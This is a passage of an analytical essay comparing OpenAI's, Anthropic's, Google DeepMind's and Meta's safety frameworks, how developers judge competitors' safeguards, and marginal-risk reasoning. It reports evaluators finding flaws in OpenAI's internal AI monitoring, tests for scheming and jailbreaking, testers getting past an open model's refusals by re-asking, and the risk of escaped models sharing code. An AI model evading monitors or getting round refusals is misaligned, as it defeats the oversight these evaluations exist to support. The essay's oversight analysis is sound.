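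Anthropic would still have its own plans and its Risk Reports, in which it must explain whether the benefits of its models justify the risks. If it relied heavily on marginal risk to go ahead, it would also have extra reporting and approval duties, but none of these measures would oblige it to stop.

In version 3.1, Anthropic added a passage about cases like this one to the introduction of the appendix. Anthropic wrote that the commitments do not prevent it from holding back models in other circumstances, and that it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer even in cases the appendix does not cover. It describes the revision in the change log as mostly clarification, and says on its policy page that it was equally free to pause under version 3.0. That is correct, since a company can always be more careful than its own policy requires. The addition gives some indication of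 Anthropic's intentions, but an outsider could not show that the company had broken it, because Anthropic could continue in a close race and say that it had strongly considered a pause and decided against one.

### Other changes up to version 3.4, and after it

The remaining revisions between February and July 2026 affect the commitments less directly. In April, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the oversight body that its board consults, the power to request an external review of a Risk Report and to approve the reviewers. Otherwise, Anthropic must get an external review only when a report covers a highly capable model and the public version is too heavily redacted for readers to judge its conclusions properly. A narrower definition of "highly capable" therefore also delays compulsory review, though the trust's new power partly offsets this.

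In May, Anthropic rewrote its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Under version 3.0, a model met the threshold if it could significantly help groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert support to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. Under the revised text, a model meets it if it could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists whom a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit, and the consequences need only be comparable to those of COVID-19 or worse. Anthropic compares the model's help with a world that has only the best AI models of 2023, so competitors' later releases do not move the threshold, as with OpenAI's 2021 baseline.

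Version 3.4 appears to be the latest as of early December 2026. In a November essay, Amodei described further steps that Anthropic had taken voluntarily and unilaterally, which he hoped to "formalize" over time. These steps follow his proposals for legislation, which include limits on the speed of development, so a later version of the policy might contain restraints that do not depend on who is ahead. He also called a general halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but added that "we would stop" if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely. That statement is broader than anything in Appendix A and does not mention competitors, but it concerns a belief that he says Anthropic does not hold.

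### Google DeepMind's condition on adoption by the field

Google DeepMind was less detailed in version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, published in 2025. It wrote that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend on" whether others in the field adopt similar ones. Unlike OpenAI, which starts with a requirement that it may later lower, Google DeepMind left open whether it would adopt the protocols at all if the rest of the field did not.

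The wording gives an outsider little to check. "May" does not commit Google DeepMind to adopting the protocols if other companies do, or to dropping them if they don't. Adoption "across the field" could mean every frontier developer, most of them, or only the largest. Suppose that three of five leading companies adopted strict security for their model weights and two refused. Google DeepMind could follow the three because the practice had become common, or decline because the two refusals made its own effort less useful, and either decision would be consistent with the sentence. Anthropic's appendix also leaves a great deal to the company's judgement, but under it the matching commitment would not apply if the two companies that refused were close to having highly capable models and could not make a strong safety case.

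Google DeepMind has since issued versions 3.0 and 3.1, so the 2025 sentence is evidence of its position at that time but may not reflect its current policy.

### Careless competitors and careful ones

OpenAI and Anthropic address the same problem with opposite defaults. OpenAI must keep its safeguards in place unless a competitor's carelessness gives it a reason to lower them. Anthropic has a general duty to delay only if it is clearly ahead or its competitors are careful enough.

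The difference matters most when the facts about a rival are uncertain, as they usually will be. OpenAI has to confirm its trigger rigorously, so its requirements stay in place if there is doubt. Anthropic's promises to delay apply only when it has clear or strong evidence, so they might not bind it even if it knew exactly as much about the rival as OpenAI did.

A rival's secrecy about its safeguards also has opposite effects on restraint. Hiding poor safeguards makes it harder for OpenAI to use its relaxation clause, while hiding good ones makes it harder for Anthropic's matching commitment to apply. Anthropic appears to recognise this, since it writes that commitments like these may help if developers invest in "legible demonstrations" of their safety work.

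Each approach also covers a case that the other does not. OpenAI has to remain more protective than the careless competitor, while Anthropic sets no such minimum for itself in Appendix A. If every leading competitor becomes more careful than Anthropic, Anthropic has to delay its highly capable models until it catches up. If all of OpenAI's competitors went further than OpenAI, its relaxation clause would not apply, and it would only have to keep the safeguards it already required.

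## Judging whether a competitor's system is comparable and less protected

OpenAI's relaxation clause and Anthropic's matching commitment each require the company to judge how capable its competitors' systems are and how well those competitors protect them. Anthropic's promise to delay while ahead requires it to judge only capability.

Developers often lack the information to make such judgements. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, Altman and Brockman wrote that the company increasingly makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards". Without that knowledge, it would be hard to "rigorously confirm" that a competitor's safeguards are weaker, as OpenAI's own clause requires. The difficulty depends on the competitor, because some systems are far easier to examine than others.

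### What outsiders can learn about a model's abilities

The best evidence comes from testing the competitor's model. If the competitor sells access to the model or publishes its weights, another developer can run the same dangerous-capability tests on it as on its own models. The developer can also read test results from governments and independent groups, and the competitor's system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks that is usually published with the model.

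Government tests are especially useful for models that competitors cannot buy. In April 2026, Anthropic gave its Mythos model only to a handful of trusted organisations because of its ability to expose security flaws, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) was still able to test it. The institute later tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which became the second model to complete one of the institute's multi-step attack simulations, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. Each company could use these results to learn roughly how its model compared with the other's at cyberattack, without relying on the other's account.

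General benchmarks are a poor substitute for such tests. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts the general gap between open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and the best closed ones at four to eight months, based on external data. That figure is weak evidence of the gap in any particular dangerous capability. For example, if a developer trained a model heavily on mathematics and software but removed virology texts from the training data, an overall score would overstate how dangerous the model is in biology.

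Testers can also miss some of what a model can do. Results depend on the tools they give it, how many attempts they allow and how much text it may produce. If testers underestimate a competitor's model, the error favours restraint under both companies' clauses, because OpenAI's trigger looks unmet and Anthropic's lead looks larger than it is. But a developer that wants to relax its safeguards can also cite this problem to claim that a competitor's model is more dangerous than its mediocre results suggest.

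Outsiders know least about models that a company uses only internally. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that the scores OpenAI published in November 2026 included an internal model clearly ahead of GPT-6.2. Competitors could not have tested that model. This is a serious gap for Anthropic's promises to delay, because they depend on whether models can automate AI research, and a company can use a model for that purpose for months without selling it.

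Even a company's own account of its progress in this area may not be enough for a competitor to judge its system. METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Part of Anthropic's case was a survey of how its staff used its models. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of its sample size and how Anthropic had framed the questions. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, the case also relied substantially on unpublished evidence, including internal test suites and monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR had seen some of this material through other work with the company, but a competitor would have only the public version.

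### AISI's comparison of open and closed models on cyber tasks

The most direct public comparison of dangerous capability covers only cyber. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the open-weight models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro with leading closed models. The open models performed about as well as frontier closed models released four to seven months earlier. In 2025, AISI measured a gap of six to ten months.

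The institute used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks in areas such as cryptography and finding software flaws, at four levels of difficulty from technically minded beginner to expert. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. V4-Pro matched Anthropic's Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

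The other kind of test used simulated networks in which a model had to carry out a whole attack by itself. One test was a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far on it as Opus 4.5, a model nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the frontier for cyber tasks. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it had fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also had no active defenders, and a model that stalled might have lacked either hacking skill or the ability to sustain a long plan.

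The study gives a developer much better evidence than a general benchmark, but it does not show that either open model has crossed a capability threshold. To draw that conclusion for OpenAI's clause, an outsider would also need to know how OpenAI had classified a closed model of similar ability. The comparison does not cover biology or AI research, and AISI warns against extending it to other capabilities. It also does not predict whether open models will match the large jumps in cyber capability that AISI saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. AISI adds that it probably underestimated the open models slightly because it did not tune its methods to them.

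Two models with the same success rate per attempt may pose quite different risks if one is much cheaper to run, which makes it harder to judge whether they are comparable. In the study, on tasks that both models solved every time, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and V4-Pro $0.28, at the developers' advertised prices. For the cost of one attempt with Opus 4.5, an attacker could make more than 40 with V4-Pro.

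### Which safeguards outsiders can test

An outsider can test whether a model refuses dangerous requests and how easily a user can get round its refusals. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports on a joint study of capability and safeguards by AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The institutes tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on a benchmark based on 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Google's Chrome browser. It did better than GLM-5.2 but much worse than the leading American models. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with offensive operations or with exploits (programs that take advantage of security flaws). A developer could use the study as good evidence that Kimi K3 was poorly protected against cyber misuse, but not that it was as capable as the best American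 models.

Good test results are harder to interpret than bad ones. A model's refusals don't work if it helps with an attack as soon as somebody asks, but even if it refuses a thousand times, a more patient attacker might find a jailbreak that the testers missed. It is also hard to tell from brief tests whether a company would notice a customer who spread a dangerous project over several accounts and many weeks.

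Outsiders can see almost nothing of other safeguards. A developer cannot tell who has access to a competitor's weights, whether the competitor would detect a theft, or whether it monitors what its models do on its own computers. A known theft or escape shows that protection failed at least once, but if none is known, the protection may be working or a failure may have gone unnoticed. It is easier to show that a competitor is careless than that it is careful, so the safeguards part of OpenAI's trigger is easier to meet than Anthropic's condition for matching.

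Open-weight models are the clearest case because much of the missing information no longer matters. The company's weight security is irrelevant once anyone can download the weights. When people run their own copies, the company also cannot monitor them, ban them or filter their requests. Even refusal training offers little protection, because users can often undo it. AISI found that safeguards barely hindered its tests of recent open models. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task, mostly in reverse engineering, and the testers got round this by asking again a few times.

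A company that sells access to a model can withdraw it or improve its filters, but people who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep and share their copies. A finding that an open-weight model is poorly protected is therefore unlikely to become outdated. The model must still be capable enough to matter, and developers can reduce the risk before release. If a company kept a dangerous ability out of its model entirely, releasing the weights would not trigger OpenAI's clause in that area.

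### The tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models

Competitors can also agree to test each other's models. In June and early July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran some of their internal safety tests on the other's public models. *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava et al., 2025) describes Anthropic's half of the work. Anthropic compared four OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, with Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. An AI agent based on Claude played the user in thousands of long simulated conversations, and another copy of Claude scored the results, usually without being shown which model it was judging.

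On most of these tests, o3 performed as well as or better than Anthropic's best public models. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with plainly harmful requests, such as planning attacks on sporting events or shopping for nuclear materials on the dark web, and a simple request was usually enough. Claude Opus 4 sometimes helped too, but it resisted more and often needed a more elaborate pretext.

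OpenAI (2025) published its results on the same day. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, OpenAI tested Claude models for jailbreaking, invented facts, scheming and "instruction hierarchy", which concerns whose instructions a model follows when they conflict. The Claude models generally did well on instruction hierarchy. In the tests for invented facts, they often declined to answer when they might have been wrong.

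Anthropic could not have used its test results to show that OpenAI's safeguards were weaker than its own. Both companies had relaxed some of the filters outside the models to let the tests run, so the tests measured how the models were inclined to behave rather than how well each company protected them. Bowman and colleagues note that filters they did not test might have blocked many of the misuses they saw. They also had no access to the private reasoning of OpenAI's models. Partly because of these limits, they did not attempt a precise numerical comparison. Their tests did not cover weight security or monitoring inside OpenAI.

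The results also became dated quickly, since OpenAI had released GPT-5 before either company published. Such tests also depend on goodwill, because a developer that suspects a competitor of weak safeguards may need that competitor's permission to check. Engadget reported that Anthropic barred OpenAI from its tools in the month of publication because OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken its terms of service by using Claude to build new GPT models.

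### Independent grades

An independent body doesn't need a competitor's permission to grade it, but the grades still depend on how open the competitor is. The best-known grades come from the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a think tank concerned with large-scale risks from technology. In the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six categories: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

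Anthropic came first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, followed by OpenAI with 2.28 and Google DeepMind with 2.01, according to eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index*. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received an F. The reviewers worked largely from public material and a survey that only five of the nine companies completed, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports. The three companies with an F were among the four that did not respond, so their overall grades alone cannot show how much they reflect bad practice rather than a lack of disclosure.

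The index also measures something different from what the clauses require. Its overall grades combine documented harms, governance and openness with technical work. A company could therefore score well by publishing a lot, even if it protected against biological misuse less effectively than a secretive competitor. Mistral, which releases open models, told the news agency AFP that the framework did not suit its approach to developing AI. A low grade is a reason to look more closely at a company, but it would be weak evidence that OpenAI's trigger had been met.

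Companies' own reports are more detailed, but they cannot replace independent evidence. Amodei has conceded this about Anthropic's reports, which run to hundreds of pages, saying that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

### Perplexity as a shared yardstick

OpenAI has proposed a common measure that could make it easier to compare models from different companies, including unreleased ones. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, argued for perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next token in a text that it has not seen before. If the model gives the correct token a probability *p*, its error on that token is −log *p*. The average error over a text of *N* tokens is the model's log-perplexity:

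log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (log *p*₁ + log *p*₂ + … + log *p*ₙ)

Lower scores are better. With natural logarithms, the usual convention, a model that always gave the correct token a probability of one half would score about 0.69.

On OpenAI's main test text, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, which scored about 0.76, began to produce what Pachocki calls groundbreaking results in mathematics. He expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. He wants developers to agree on a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, that none of them will cross until they can better understand and monitor what models do.

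Pachocki acknowledges that scores from different companies are hard to compare. Companies train on different data and use different test texts. OpenAI's scores come from its internal code, which competitors cannot normally use. Companies may also cut text into tokens differently. For example, two models might make the same total error of 200 on a passage. If one company's system divides the passage into 250 tokens and the other's into 200, the models will score 0.80 and 1.00 per token, although they predict the passage equally well.

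Microsoft avoided both problems. It already divided text the same way as OpenAI, and it had OpenAI's permission to test its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text. The model scored 0.819, which Microsoft considered roughly level with the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that companies might in future report error per byte, which would not depend on how they divided the text. They would still need a shared test text that none of them had trained on.

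A second objection is that perplexity mainly measures pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, and misses later gains. Thezvi observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have similar scores because most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and from models that reason at length before answering. Two systems with the same score could therefore have very different capabilities. Pachocki also concedes this point, and adds that perplexity does not directly correspond to any task that people care about. A developer could not tell from a perplexity score whether a competitor's model would help someone build a biological weapon.

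There is also a limit to how well any model can predict a text, and nobody knows what it is. As models approach it, smaller improvements in the score will correspond to larger gains in ability. The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's published curve may be an artefact of measurement. Thezvi doubts this but thinks it is possible, and notes that OpenAI had little test data.

It is also unclear how the limits would work. Pachocki's proposal does not define the milestone that developers would have to reach or name anyone to verify it, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Altman and Brockman endorsed perplexity eight days later but, as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, did not say where the first limit should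 be. Even if developers settled these questions, perplexity would help them compare capabilities but not safeguards.

### What embedded evaluators could reveal

Embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside a company with access similar to its staff's, could learn much of what competitors cannot see. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes Amodei arguing that they can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows its stated practices. They could find out, for example, whether a company's monitoring covers all its internal models or only some.

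A competitor benefits only from what the evaluators can publish. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees equipment, office space and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessors. METR can publish without Anthropic's approval, though Anthropic may redact information such as customer data and some details of its models' design. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Evaluators at the lowest of Anthropic's three levels of access need permission to publish.

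OpenAI's terms were tighter in a pilot review that ran from July to August 2026. METR and another non-profit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine its internal monitoring system, and the researchers found several weaknesses. OpenAI received a 61-page report. The public got only a broad summary, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and the evaluators were not free to disclose that it had done so. A competitor that read such a summary would learn that OpenAI's monitoring had flaws, but might not learn enough to tell whether its own was better.

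Because METR has worked inside both companies, it could in principle compare their safeguards and publish only its conclusion. That would show whether one company's system is less protected without revealing its secrets to the other. But companies fear that evaluators will pass information to their rivals, and ranking them would increase that fear. METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes a broader plan to assess the risk of losing control of AI at each company and combine the results into public assessments of the whole industry. If those assessments did not single out companies, they would not show which of them was careless.

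Evaluators also depend on the companies they assess. METR's *Featured Research* says that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments but has used access and free computing that companies provided. Thezvi argues that AI companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly because they want to protect their intellectual property. A company also doesn't have to admit evaluators just because a competitor doubts its safeguards. Careless companies have more reason than careful ones to keep evaluators out, so embedded evaluators will probably do more to help careful companies show that they are careful than to expose careless ones.

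### How often an honest judge would be wrong

Even with good evidence, a developer will sometimes misjudge a competitor, and each review is another chance to do so. In an illustrative case, a developer reviews four competitors six times each, and all four have adequate safeguards throughout. Each review has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly finding that the safeguards are weak. The chance that all 24 reviews are correct is 0.95²⁴, or about 29 per cent, so the chance of at least one false finding is about 71 per cent. OpenAI's clause requires only one careless competitor, so a single error could meet this part of the trigger.

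Real errors would not be fully independent, because a developer that misunderstands a competitor's security once will probably misunderstand it the same way next time. If all six reviews of a company shared the same error, there would in effect be only four chances to go wrong, and the risk would fall to about 19 per cent. But later reviews would fail to correct the mistake, so the developer might keep its safeguards low for much longer.

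A second assessment would help if it were independent of the first. If two assessors each had a 5 per cent chance of wrongly finding the safeguards weak, and both had to agree, the chance of a false finding would drop to 0.25 per cent per review, and the chance of at least one in all 24 reviews would be about 6 per cent. The risk would fall much less if both assessors relied on the same system card, because anything missing from it would mislead them both.

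These figures also depend on the judge having nothing to gain. OpenAI and Anthropic each decide whether their own clauses apply, and both have more freedom if they conclude that a competitor is capable and careless. Even honest staff might check an inconvenient finding three times and a convenient one once, or stop testing as soon as a competitor's model fails. If such habits doubled the error rate to 10 per cent, the chance of at least one false trigger in 24 independent reviews would rise to about 92 per cent.

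A developer could guard against this by deciding which tests to use, and which results would count, before a competitor releases anything. Neither company has done so in its framework. Governments found it hard to agree on what the evidence of suspected secret nuclear tests showed, even with instruments built to detect such tests.

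## Judging whether lower safeguards would add to the overall risk

Even if OpenAI knew that a competitor had released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, it would still have to assess whether relaxing its own would "meaningfully increase" the overall risk of severe harm. This is in effect a marginal-risk calculation, and OpenAI does not explain in its framework how it would do it or how large an increase it would consider meaningful.

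### The calculation

Expected harm is the probability of a harmful event multiplied by its size, added up over all the events that might happen. To apply its condition, OpenAI would need three estimates:

- the expected harm if only the competitor's model is available
- the expected harm if OpenAI's model is available too, under full safeguards
- the expected harm if both are available and OpenAI has relaxed its safeguards.

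The condition concerns how much expected harm rises when OpenAI relaxes its safeguards. The estimate for the competitor's model alone shows how much harm would happen anyway.

In an invented example, 100 people want a model's help with a weapon, and each person who gets it adds 1 unit of expected harm. Ninety of them would get help from the competitor's model anyway, which adds 90 units. OpenAI's full safeguards fail one time in ten, so one of the other ten people gets help and the total is 91 units. Relaxed safeguards fail half the time, so five of the ten get help and the total is 95. Relaxing the safeguards therefore adds 4 units, or about 4 per cent.

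When the two models are equally useful, the general formula is:

increase = *N* × (1 − *s*) × (*r* − *f*) × *h*

Here *N* is the number of would-be misusers, *s* is the share of them who would get equal help elsewhere, *f* is the chance that full safeguards fail, *r* is the chance that relaxed safeguards fail, and *h* is the expected harm from each person who gets help. In the example, the increase is 100 × 0.1 × 0.4 × 1 = 4.

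The table changes one assumption at a time. In the last row, OpenAI's model is twice as useful to a misuser as the competitor's, and misusers with access to both choose OpenAI's whenever they can get past its safeguards.

| Invented case | Competitor's model alone | With OpenAI's model, full safeguards | With OpenAI's model, relaxed safeguards | Increase from relaxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 of 100 have an equal substitute | 90 | 91 | 95 | 4% |
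| 50 of 100 have an equal substitute | 50 | 55 | 75 | 36% |
| 90 of 100 have a substitute, but OpenAI's model is twice as useful | 90 | 101 | 145 | 44% |

OpenAI relaxes its safeguards by the same amount in every row, yet the result ranges from 4 to 44 per cent. The result depends on how many misusers have a substitute and how good that substitute is, and nobody can measure either with much precision. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company would also have to work out which safeguards it could reduce, and by how much, before the overall risk rose too far.

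The word "meaningfully" is open to interpretation. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) defines a substantial increase in marginal risk as one that is "greater than detectable". That would be a strict standard if anyone could measure the risk well, but with present methods even a large increase might go undetected. A percentage can also make a large harm look small. If each unit in the table stood for 1,000 expected deaths, the 4 per cent increase in the first row would be 4,000 deaths, enough to meet OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

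### When a competitor's model is a real substitute

The argument for relaxing safeguards against misuse assumes that would-be misusers know about the competitor's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two assumptions questionable and the last one unlikely. A misuser might not know that the less protected model can help with a weapon, or might already use the better-known model and find the less protected one hard to set up. Models can also have different strengths, so a person might get further with both than with either alone.

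These objections matter most for amateurs. A skilled team will probably find the least protected model and get it running, whatever OpenAI does. But OpenAI's High threshold for biological and chemical weapons is about novices, who are more likely to try a famous chatbot than to run an open-weight model on rented computers. So OpenAI should be slow to assume that a substitute exists in practice there.

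Relaxing security against the theft of weights would add little risk if an open-weight model of equal ability were already available, because a thief could use that model instead. A competitor's model that is available only through a website is not an adequate substitute, however poor its filters are, because it does not give a thief what stolen weights would. Google DeepMind reasons this way in version 3.0 of its framework, dated September 2025. According to Williams and colleagues, the company removed its earlier sentence about depending on adoption across the field, but wrote that it may adjust its recommended security levels if a model's capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of publicly available models with weaker security.

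Substitution is weakest for loss of control, where each model is a separate source of danger. Williams and colleagues give the example of a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing a loss-of-control event. A second such model would roughly double the chance, to 1 − 0.99² = 1.99 per cent if the two risks are independent. Several escaped models might also exchange code or make one another's behaviour worse. Marginal risk is also hard to calculate here. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) calculates it by estimating each step of a harmful scenario without language models, as a baseline, and then with them, but notes that loss-of-control scenarios have no such baseline.

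The doubling holds only while the risks are small and independent. A reply to *marginal risk is bs*, a post on the forum LessWrong that attacks the concept, gives the example of three developers, each with an 80 per cent chance of building an AI powerful enough to kill everyone. The first to succeed decides the outcome, and its system has a 10 per cent chance of being safe. The chance of disaster is 89.28 per cent with three developers and 86.4 per cent with two, so the third adds less than 3 percentage points. The post's author accepted that adding the risks together overstates the effect of one more developer when the risk is this high, but replied that it is more accurate for smaller risks. The author also conceded that developers' risks are correlated because they use similar technology. If two models share the same hidden flaw, the second adds less risk than it would if the risks were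 independent.

The number of ordinary accidents depends on how many people use a model. If a chatbot sometimes gives harmful medical advice or encourages suicide, as Williams and colleagues note, each company that lowers its protections exposes more users, and a competitor's harmful chatbot does not reduce that exposure. However, most such accidents fall short of OpenAI's definition of severe harm, so they would not count under its condition unless they added up to thousands of deaths or grave injuries.

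### Several developers relaxing at once

A developer can correctly calculate how much risk it would add, and total risk can still rise a lot. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that one competitor's system contributes 100 units of expected harm, and five other developers each contribute 1 unit with full safeguards and 10 without. The total is 105 while all five keep their safeguards.

If one of the five relaxes its safeguards, it adds 9 units, an increase of under 9 per cent. Each of the five can make the same calculation. If they all relax their safeguards, the total reaches 150, which is 43 per cent more than before. Each would still be far more protective than the careless competitor, contributing 10 units compared with its 100.

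The increase looks even smaller if the developers relax one after another and each measures from the current total. The first developer raises the total from 105 to 114, or by 8.6 per cent. The fifth raises it from 141 to 150, or by only 6.4 per cent, although it adds as much expected harm as the first.

*marginal risk is bs* makes the same point with an example of ten companies. If each company raises the risk by 1 per cent in a month, the total risk rises by about 10 per cent, even though each company's contribution is small.

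One remedy would be for each developer to calculate what would happen if every company in its position also lowered its safeguards. In the example, each would then have to justify a 43 per cent increase in total risk. Another would be a shared limit. If the five developers agreed to raise the total by at most 10 per cent, they could add 10.5 units between them, enough for one developer to relax its safeguards but not for two. They would then have to decide which one could do so, and no regulator or industry body currently makes that decision.

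A developer could object that it controls only its own safeguards, so if the other four are going to relax theirs anyway, keeping its own in place prevents only 9 units of harm. That is correct as long as its decision does not influence theirs, but it does not make the total harm acceptable. OpenAI's phrase "overall risk" could cover the combined effect of several companies' decisions, but OpenAI promises to assess only the effect of its own adjustment.

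### A baseline that rises with each release

The result of a marginal-risk calculation also depends on the date of the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* (Alaga and Chen, 2025) separates a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a post-AI baseline that includes the most dangerous models already available. With a post-AI baseline, every release becomes part of the baseline for the next one.

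Small increases in risk add up when each model is compared only with the one before it. If each new model raises the risk of a biological attack by 10 per cent, the risk more than doubles after eight releases (1.1⁸ ≈ 2.14), though no developer would have reported an increase of more than 10 per cent. A company could even pass a strict test by splitting one large advance into several releases, an objection that *marginal risk is bs* also raises.

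OpenAI's condition doesn't set a starting date for measuring added risk. After one adjustment, the next would naturally be assessed against the new, higher level of risk, so several adjustments could each pass even if their combined increase in risk would not. OpenAI could prevent this by measuring every adjustment against the level of risk at the time of the first.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use fixed baselines elsewhere. OpenAI focuses most on dangers that are "net new", meaning that nobody could cause them without frontier AI, using only existing tools such as those available in 2021. Google DeepMind measures one of its thresholds for weapons of mass destruction against a baseline without generative AI, in a passage that METR reproduces. Microsoft, by contrast, considers what a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weight models, and Amazon compares its models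 with publicly available research and existing tools. Williams and colleagues counted thirteen published frameworks in October 2025 and found that at least six of the companies considered risk relative to competitors' models, explicitly or implicitly.

In its 2023 policy, Anthropic defined its safety levels relative to a baseline without other advanced AI systems, explaining that counting other companies' language models could lead to a race to the bottom. It departed from that position in an October 2024 footnote.

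*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) observes that most mature safety-critical industries judge risk against a stable baseline, while AI developers choose different ones. It warns that, as a result, absolute risk could grow across the field without anyone detecting it. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use and be ready to reduce the combined risk by the time it becomes unacceptable.

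A fixed baseline has drawbacks too. It shows how much AI has changed the risk since a certain year, but a developer deciding whether to delay a release also needs to know how much harm the delay would prevent now. If ten equally dangerous models are already free to download, a comparison with 2021 will greatly overstate the benefit of delaying. Developers could publish both results. The comparison with 2021 would show whether the total risk was becoming too high, and the comparison with today's models would show how much one company could reduce it.

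### Meta's "uniquely enable" threshold

A developer can also make the comparison earlier, when it decides whether a model is dangerous. Meta (2025) did this in its first framework, which said Meta would stop developing a model that reached the Critical threshold. A model reached that threshold if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could lead to catastrophe and Meta could not mitigate the risk. In a definition that Williams and colleagues reproduce, Meta added that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model".

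Under a literal reading of that definition, a second dangerous model would not meet the threshold. Suppose a competitor's model can already guide a small group through making a biological weapon, and Meta builds a model that can do the same. The scenario could occur without Meta's model, so Meta's model would not be Critical. If both companies used this test, neither model would be Critical while the other was available.

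Meta's lower thresholds did not clearly cover a model that enabled a threat scenario, but not uniquely. Meta classed a model as High, and would not release it, if it gave significant help towards a scenario but did not enable anyone to carry it out. A model that enabled the scenario went beyond that definition, but it did not meet the definition of Critical unless it did so uniquely. Meta's reviewers might sensibly have treated such a model as High anyway. But if they measured its help against what competitors' models already gave, they could have classed it as Moderate, the level at which Meta would release it.

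A competitor's release could also have removed a danger from Meta's framework. Meta covered only "net new" outcomes, meaning those that people could not bring about with existing tools and resources, and said it might drop outcomes that no longer met its criteria. OpenAI credits Meta's framework with partly inspiring its own criteria, but Meta's version did not exclude frontier AI from those existing tools. An outcome might therefore have stopped counting as net new as soon as any company's model made it possible, even though the danger was then real.

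Meta has since replaced the test. Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, the second version of its policy, Meta assesses whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario. Meta announced the new version on 8 April 2026 in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Two models can both contribute substantially to the same scenario, so Meta's model no longer passes the test automatically when a competitor's model is equally dangerous.

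Meta still compares its models with others. For each frontier model, it picks a "reference class" of comparable models from Meta and other companies, and uses it to anticipate risks and decide which assessments and safeguards might apply. It also considers test results and reported incidents from other relevant models when it judges the risk that remains after safeguards. Much of this is useful, since a competitor's accident can reveal a danger that Meta's tests missed. How much protection the new threshold gives depends on whether Meta's reviewers measure a model's contribution to risk against a world without such models or against the models already on the market.

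*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) argues that most frameworks measure how far a model "uniquely" enables harm relative to earlier AI systems, and that this can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal. The criticism is fair to Meta's 2025 text but less fair to OpenAI's biological threshold, which has a fixed baseline.

### Comparison under the EU's code of practice

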